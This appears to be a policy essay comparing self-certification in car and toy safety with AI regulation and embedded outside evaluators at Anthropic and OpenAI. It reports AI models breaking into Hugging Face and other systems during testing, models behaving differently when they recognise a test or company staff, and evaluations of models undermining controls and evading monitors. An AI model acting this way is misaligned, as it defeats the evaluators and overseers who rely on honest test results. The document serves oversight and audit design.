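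The agency's work has serious weaknesses. In 2022, the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that the compliance office had no documented procedures for reviewing its contractors' test reports. A second audit, DOT OIG (2023), sampled 35 defect investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021. The agency had missed its own time targets in 33 of them, according to Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes take*. The agency's staff has also fallen, from the equivalent of 782 full-time employees in 2025 to 590 in 2026, and its enforcement funding fell from $19.3 million to $15.7 million, according to NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*.

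### Toys in Europe and America

Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive, a manufacturer can declare that its own toy complies if it has followed harmonized standards, the technical rules that European standards bodies write to fill in a law's details. It must go to a notified body, an outside certifier designated by a national government, in four cases: no harmonized standard covers all the toy's risks, the manufacturer did not follow the standard in full, the EU published the standard with a restriction, or the manufacturer thinks the toy needs an outside check. A new toy regulation entered into force in January 2026 and will replace the directive in August 2030. Manufacturers that follow the standards will still be able to self-declare, but each toy will need a digital "product passport" that customs officers and shoppers can look up.

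The United States moved away from self-declaration after a wave of recalls in 2007 over lead paint on imported toys. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires laboratories accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission to test toys meant for children 12 and under. The laboratories are independent, though the manufacturer or importer pays them.

*Playing it safe* (Larson and Jordan, 2019) used toy recalls to compare the two systems and concluded that third-party testing protected children better than manufacturers' declarations did. Differences in manufacturing can't easily explain this result, because much the same factories supply both markets. China made 79% of the toys sold in the United States and Europe in the first nine months of 2023, according to a consumer advocate's testimony to a congressional commission (Murray, 2024).

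Recalls are a poor measure of danger, though, because they include only the problems someone found, as do the failures that AI companies disclose. A market with more thorough inspectors can have safer toys and still have more recalls. European recalls come from some thirty national authorities that differ in how hard they look, while American ones come from a single commission. By Murray's count, the commission recalled 23 toys in 2023, but we can't tell from that number alone whether few toys were dangerous or few dangerous toys were found.

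Besides requiring laboratory tests, the 2008 law cut the lead allowed in children's products and raised penalties. Even if recalls measured danger perfectly, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tests.

Direct tests of toys avoid part of the problem, and they show that failure rates depend heavily on the seller. According to a 2022 European Commission factsheet, 9% of the 94 toys in a joint test by EU authorities broke limits on dangerous chemicals, and 37% failed once inspectors also counted missing warnings, markings and instructions. A year earlier, authorities had bought 92 toys from web shops outside the EU, and 84% failed, which the Commission attributes largely to mechanical tests. The two projects tested for different hazards, so the real gap may be somewhat narrower.

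The trade association for European toymakers got worse results. Toy Industries of Europe's *The online toy safety gap* reports that 96% of 70 toys bought online broke the rules and 86% had serious safety faults, such as small parts that could choke a child. The association's members compete with the sellers it tested, and Toy Industries of Europe (2025) cautions that it bought only unbranded toys and unknown brands from sellers outside the EU, so the figures don't describe toys in general. They do show how unreliable a declaration can be when the authorities can't reach the person who signed it.

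Compulsory laboratory tests don't solve that problem. The United States requires them, but its Government Accountability Office finds that the Consumer Product Safety Commission still has difficulty ensuring compliance because so many products arrive at American ports. A seller who would sign a false declaration in Europe can also ship an untested toy to America.

### What makes a self-declaration credible

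The experience with cars and toys suggests five conditions under which a buyer can reasonably rely on a manufacturer's word.

Manufacturers need a measurable standard to certify their own products, so that someone else who runs the same test gets the same answer. EU toy law includes this condition by requiring an outside body to assess a toy when no complete standard exists. But a standard covers only the dangers its authors thought of. Defects, most of which violate no standard, accounted for 73% of American vehicle recalls in 2025. Self-certification still works for cars because the law also requires manufacturers to recall cars with dangerous faults that no standard covers.

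Someone independent must sample products after sale. Even 118 tests can have some deterrent effect, because a design flaw is present in every car of that model and a single test can reveal it. A test of one car will usually miss a fault that affects one car in a hundred, and the American system relies on complaints from owners to find such faults.

Volkswagen defeated a measurable standard by programming its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly only while the test lasted. The Environmental Protection Agency certifies cars before they go on sale, based largely on the makers' own tests. Its laboratory missed the cheating, which researchers caught by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. The fraud led the agency's inspector general to audit its controls (EPA OIG, 2018). Government approval before sale did not prevent the fraud because the approval depended on the test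 that the cars could recognize.

To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed the gain. Suppose a carmaker saves $30 on each of a million cars by leaving out a part that a standard requires. If caught, it has to repair the cars at $300 each, and about 73% of owners bring them in, the average for recalls begun in 2024. The recall would cost about $220 million, so cheating becomes unprofitable once the chance of being caught passes about 14%. The law also allows fines, which Congress capped at $105 million, before inflation, for a related series of violations. Adding a fine of that size lowers the threshold to about 9%.

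Fines have recently added little to the deterrent. The car safety agency announced no new civil penalty settlements in 2025, according to the law firm Honigman's *DOT Regulatory Outlook*. Most of the deterrent is therefore the cost of a recall, which worries a manufacturer less if it expects nobody to notice a fault for ten years.

Faults must be traceable to the product and the product to its maker. Every American car has an identification number, and the states register its owner. Recalled tires, equipment and child seats are harder to find, which the agency attributes mainly to missing ownership information. Average completion rates for their 2024 recalls ranged from 12% to 57%, depending on the type. Tracing is hardest with toys sold online. Toy Industries of Europe found identical-looking toys on several platforms under different sellers, manufacturers or "EU responsible persons", the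 representatives who are supposed to answer for a foreign product. Some of these representatives were linked to several unsafe or recalled toys.

Finally, a recall must be able to prevent most of the harm. With cars it usually can, because a faulty car tends to injure a few people at a time and complaints accumulate before most of the injuries happen. Repairs must also come quickly. Makers had a final repair ready within two months for 79% of the vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles, and 41 recalls covering 6 million vehicles took more than a year. Software has made some repairs faster, and in 2025 makers could fix about 4.4 million recalled vehicles at least partly by sending an update over the air.

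### What the EU AI Act lets companies certify

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, borrows its structure from European product safety law. It classifies some AI systems as "high-risk" and requires a conformity assessment before they go on sale. For most of these systems, Article 43 lets the provider, the company that develops the system, do the assessment itself through "internal control", a procedure set out in Annex VI.

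The provider verifies that its quality management follows the Act, examines its technical documents to see whether the system meets the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the same mark that appears on toys. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, a 2021 study of the draft law, compared the procedure to an internal audit.

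| Kind of AI | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has followed harmonized standards in full; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever already assesses the product, often an outside body | August 2, 2028 |
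| General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude | No conformity assessment; separate duties apply | Since August 2, 2025 |

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, lists the new dates for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements applied.

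The European standards bodies missed their 2025 target for those standards. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial run on software that reads emotions from people's faces. The trial could not count as a legal assessment because it used a German catalog of AI tests, which is not a harmonized standard. Since the software is a biometric system, its provider would need an outside body to assess it until the standards exist.

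The delay may therefore make outside certifiers less necessary. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that only biometric systems would need the special certifiers the draft created, and only until harmonized standards covered them. If the standards were ready before the law applied, the certifiers might never be needed. The final Act kept this design, and the delay leaves until December 2027 to finish the standards.

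For the other stand-alone systems, the Act is more lenient than the toy directive, because their providers can assess themselves even if no standard exists. A company that sells software to rank job applicants must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a much less precise requirement than stopping within 70 meters. The software's faults are also hard to notice. A driver knows when the brakes fail, but a rejected applicant rarely learns whether the software was biased or another candidate was better, so complaints won't accumulate as they do about cars. An outsider may not see the system at any stage, because the Act also leaves fundamental rights assessments, which examine a system's effect on people, to the organizations that use it (*Addressing the regulatory gap*, 2024).

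### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The most capable models, which could help with weapons or cyberattacks, fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice explaining how to do this, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed but Meta refused to sign.

Companies that sign the code agree, under its safety chapter, to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer is exempt from outside testing if it can show that the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It is also exempt if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty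 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code also asks developers to give some outside researchers free access to the model after release.

This is more than the Act requires of a company that sells hiring software, and more than California's SB 53 requires. But the developer still chooses the evaluator and decides whether an exception applies. The exception for similar models resembles the argument that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, and it carries the same risk that many small steps could add up to a large one. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, has been able to fine developers only since August 2026. The Omnibus also widened its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

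### Frontier models measured against the conditions

Self-certification needs a measurable standard, which frontier models largely lack. Developers can measure a model's score on a set of virology questions as precisely as a car's stopping distance, but nobody has established which score means that the model would help a novice make a weapon, as OpenAI's unexplained verdict on o3 showed. Two honest testers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, which would be very unusual for brakes.

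A government could still publish a test procedure, as the car safety agency does, and run it on every major model. It would have to keep the questions secret, and even then a model could recognize the test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code for this, but language models already behave differently, without being programmed to, with people they take for AI company employees, as Transluce found.

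Independent sampling after sale is in one respect easier for AI models than for cars or toys. All copies of a model are identical, so a tester needs only one, and anyone can buy access without the developer knowing. But a developer can change a model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and earlier test results then apply only to the old version. A customer's account also has safeguards on, so a tester still needs the developer's cooperation to find out what the model could do without them.

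Sampling after sale also comes too late for some of the worst failures, because an unreleased model, unlike a car parked at the factory, can endanger the public. The models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing OpenAI's own tests, and the disputed clause about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned use by OpenAI's staff.

Fines for AI developers are small compared with the possible gains from breaking the rules. For a developer that earns $50 billion a year, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about ten minutes of revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which in this case would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the expected fine is about one day of revenue, and the developer could easily gain more than that by launching two weeks ahead of a rival. Carmakers must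 pay for recalls on top of any fine, whereas a developer that withdraws a model loses sales but has nothing to repair. Liability for accidents could make up the difference, but only up to the value of what the company owns.

How easily a fault can be traced depends on the model. Developers of closed models can log every conversation, which gives them a better record than carmakers have, although logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms was off for months without anyone noticing. A cyberattack leaves evidence on the victim's computers, which is how Hugging Face found its intruder. If someone used a model to plan a biological attack, the pathogen would contain no evidence of the model's role. If they had downloaded the model's weights, the developer would have no logs to search either.

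Recalls work better for closed models than for cars. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, while on average more than a quarter of cars recalled in 2024 were still unrepaired more than a year later. For faults that hurt people one at a time and draw complaints, such as flattery, bias or bad medical advice, self-assessment backed by user reports and quick withdrawal could work about as well as it does for cars. This would also require someone outside the developer to look for slow harms that users don't notice.

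OpenAI can't recall its open-weight model gpt-oss. A developer also can't take back instructions that a closed model has already given to someone who wants to build a weapon, or regain sole control of a stolen model. Car safety depends on learning from the first few accidents, but with a catastrophic risk the first accident may do most of the harm. These risks therefore have to be checked before release, and in some cases before the company's own staff use the model widely. At that stage a regulator can't buy the product to test it, as it can buy a car from a dealer.

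## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: verifying tests that the developer runs

Outside evaluators who can't obtain a model independently can still work inside the company that develops it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every company building the most advanced models give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access" to its systems (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The outsiders would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12.

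Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company. The company still runs most of the tests, using its own model snapshots, engineers and computing power, and the evaluators check them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testing that version could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Such testing also reveals little about how well a company monitors the models that its own staff use.

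### Five ways to check a developer's tests

An outsider can check a developer's tests in several ways, and each can catch a different kind of bias:

| Check | Bias it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the method | Badly chosen tests, weak plans for elicitation, vague thresholds | Whether staff followed the plan |
| Reading the evidence | Conclusions or summaries more reassuring than the results | Results that staff never recorded or handed over |
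| Rerunning a sample | Wrong scores and lucky ones | Dangers that the developer's tests don't cover |
| Watching the tests | Half-hearted elicitation, discarded runs | Choices made before the observer arrived |
| Running new tests | Blind spots in the developer's choice of tests | Abilities that the outsider fails to elicit |

Reviewing the method is the cheapest, and the outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment found real weaknesses this way without running anything themselves.

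An outside evaluator can read only the evidence that the developer hands over. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company supplied existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Gathering such records can expose a problem before the evaluator sees them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's July search for break-ins by its models missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

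Rerunning a sample works only if the outsider picks it. Suppose a developer reports 200 scores, of which 10 are wrong. An outsider who reruns 30 of them at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one error. If the developer suggests which 30 to rerun, its staff will probably offer the scores they are surest of, which would lower that chance.

Watching the tests addresses the problem of hidden action, because the observer can see how many attempts staff gave the model and whether they stopped as soon as they got a convenient result. But people try harder when someone is watching, so a scheduled visit may reveal little about an ordinary week. An embedded evaluator with access to the live systems could observe the tests on any day.

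An outsider who runs new tests decides what to measure, so the developer's preferences matter less. But an outsider's failure to find anything dangerous is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason a developer's is. Working inside the company could also distort the results. Transluce found that models become more cautious with people they take for AI company employees, and they may do the same with an evaluator who uses a company account.

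### METR moves into Anthropic

In October 2026, METR did a very light check at Anthropic and began a much deeper one. The light check covered the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but thought Anthropic's report came nowhere near ruling out misalignment. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

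The reviewers could judge whether the conclusion followed from the facts in the report, but they could not independently verify those facts. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, and they expected different terms in future.

Anthropic made that announcement on October 15, five days before the review came out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess. Six METR staff received company computers and office space, and they can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as fully as the company's own risk assessors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according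 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research, and a committee of the British House of Commons later asked about the basis for the redactions. In a letter dated December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, citing much the same reasons as Anthropic had before. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off" that the company continues to assess. The committee could have read the evidence in private, so this refusal is harder to justify than withholding the evidence from the public.

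METR's staff own no stock, which removes one source of bias, but sitting beside the people they assess may add another. Moore and colleagues' experiment with agents and clients gave some hint of this effect. Anthropic could limit the risk by rotating the evaluators, or by having METR staff who never visit the office review the conclusions.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with four organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The terms for Transluce and Apollo are much tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

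| Term | METR's October review of Anthropic's report | METR inside Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report only | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| Payment | None | None, apart from free use of models | None; OpenAI pays for computing | Unclear |
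| Redaction | Anthropic could redact anything | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Veto | Yes, not used | No | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Apollo can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo proves it independently |
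| Scope | One section of one report | METR's own risk assessments | Internal alignment tests, for six weeks | Whether models try to undermine controls, for four months |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about these limits. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will start in early December. They will be able to read models' raw reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report their requests and any OpenAI refused.

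Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which are the models the public knows least about and the ones that worried the employees who spoke to Axios. It could learn something alarming about such a model and be unable to tell the public. It can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings and can hear disputes about access. The committee doesn't report to OpenAI's executives, though its members belong to the board that oversees the company.

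According to the terms collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six people from Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls, that strong tests don't provoke such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

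The rule about conversations would apply if, for example, an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI formally confirmed it or if Apollo found the gap in the records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but a single refusal would prove little, because a company may refuse to confirm a trade secret as readily as an embarrassing fact.

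Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly essential to the agreement, and Apollo has already used that right. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

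METR's part looks more promising. It will examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR will set its own priorities and conduct its own experiments within that run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire still has a conflict of interest to manage if the company it evaluates has tried to buy it.

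### How much assurance each arrangement gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that can be used to compare these arrangements. At level one, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level two requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a baseline for all frontier developers and level two as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report among the first level-one audits.

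On this scale, METR's October review belongs at level one. METR's team inside Anthropic has the kind of access that level two calls for, but level two requires more than access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making, including how it divides its computing power. Anthropic withdrew METR's planned check of that division. OpenAI's pilots seem closer to level one because each covers a narrow subject, even where the evaluators can see raw reasoning or training records.

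Looking at the whole company matters because an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor who tested the biology filters on the public version of Claude in early 2026 could have accurately reported that they worked, while contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms had no filters. A flagship product is the obvious choice for an audit, and it is probably the product the company has protected best.

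Audits also go out of date when a company changes a model or the filters and tools around it, so Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should expire automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. Transluce's report on its six weeks of work will describe OpenAI's alignment tests as they stand this winter. If OpenAI replaces half of those tests in March, readers should stop relying on the parts of the report that cover the replaced tests.

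The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would all gain influence if companies accepted more outside scrutiny. This is a reason to discount their view of how urgently companies need audits, but it hardly affects how useful the scale is.

### When rivals test each other

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another kind of outside check by testing each other's models. A rival has the skill and equipment that many nonprofits lack and, unlike the developer, would gain from finding faults. A clean result from a rival should therefore be more reassuring than one from the model's own developer.

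Anthropic's tests put models in difficult simulated situations, often over long conversations, to look for behavior that ordinary testing before release is less likely to catch. According to VentureBeat, models that reason before answering generally performed well and could resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than one of the Claude models. Anthropic had nothing to gain from that last finding, which makes it more believable. Anthropic also argued that companies should compare findings, because no single team could explore all the ways to design these scenarios. Doing so would help with the blind spots that even honest developers have.

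Rivals may go easy on each other if they expect to repeat the exercise. Suppose a company gains 3 by publishing a harsh report on its rival and loses 5 when the rival publishes one about it. In a single round, each does better by being harsh whatever the other does, so both lose 2. If they test each other every few months, each can punish a harsh report with another, so both may prefer to be gentle and lose nothing. The public would then read two gentle reports and think them more independent than they were. Rivals also share an interest in convincing regulators that the industry is safe. A government could reduce both problems by choosing which company tests which model and requiring the full results.

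### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Outside checks protect the public only if someone acts on the results. The best evidence on whether anyone does comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center. Researchers there gathered 449 reports on advanced models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, and looked for public evidence of what happened next.

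| Step in the count | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86%) |

Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

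Companies may have acted on some of the findings in that 86%, because a response counted only if the company publicly described a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Companies fix many problems quietly, and a new model may have solved others. If developers had privately dealt with half of the 154, the share of significant findings with a response would be 57% instead of 14%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. That makes it hard to rely on outside testing as a check, because a company has little reason to fix an expensive problem if nobody will know whether it did.

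The gpt-oss review shows that better records are possible, because both OpenAI and METR tracked which recommendations the company had adopted. Embedded evaluators could extend this practice by returning after a few months to inspect the systems directly and publish a list of which problems the company had fixed. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modeled on those for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance.

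### Access, evidence and control of the scope

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states one objection to the whole approach, that letting evaluators inside a company proves nothing about what happens there. In EconoTimes' account of the Anthropic arrangement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, makes the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

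Some of the evidence still requires access. METR could not have compared Anthropic's public and private estimates of AI-accelerated research without reading both. The objection is strongest against conclusions that only one team of evaluators can check, since the public then has to trust METR much as it had to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the models, but a second team with the same access would be better. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to admit several organizations and let them say where their conclusions differ.

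The developer also decides what the outsiders may examine. OpenAI chose the four organizations, approved Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Even an evaluator who is honest within an assigned area can't report on dangers outside it. Companies have good reasons for some limits, since outsiders could leak secrets or customers' data. But the people who set the limits also know the company's weak points. Publishing refused requests helps, because readers can then see where the evaluator wanted to look. It doesn't reveal the questions that the evaluator never thought to ask, which are more likely to occur to people who hear what staff discuss every day.

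Gyges goes further, arguing that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has too few staff, its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and it acknowledges strong social ties between some of its people and employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparably close ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

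METR's published criticism of Anthropic's February and August reports answers part of this, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to point out flaws in the company's survey. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no compensation for any of its risk assessments. But Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't ask a government supervisor to leave over embarrassing findings, whereas Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, and METR can't order the company to delay a model. Legislation could give embedded evaluators a right to stay and a regulator to report to, which would make Amodei's comparison with banking more accurate.

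OpenAI's program falls short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That gives an employee with a serious worry good reason to keep quiet or call a reporter instead.

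OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Both statements may be true, and a short trial is a reasonable way to find security problems before opening more systems. But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a separate agreement among AI companies, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

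The evaluators also accepted less access than they had asked for. The open letter of September 18 called for access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed it in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce agreed to OpenAI's terms, perhaps because only a limited pilot was on offer. The two organizations intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce's report on the first six weeks will list the requests that OpenAI refused, so outsiders will be able to compare them with the new terms.
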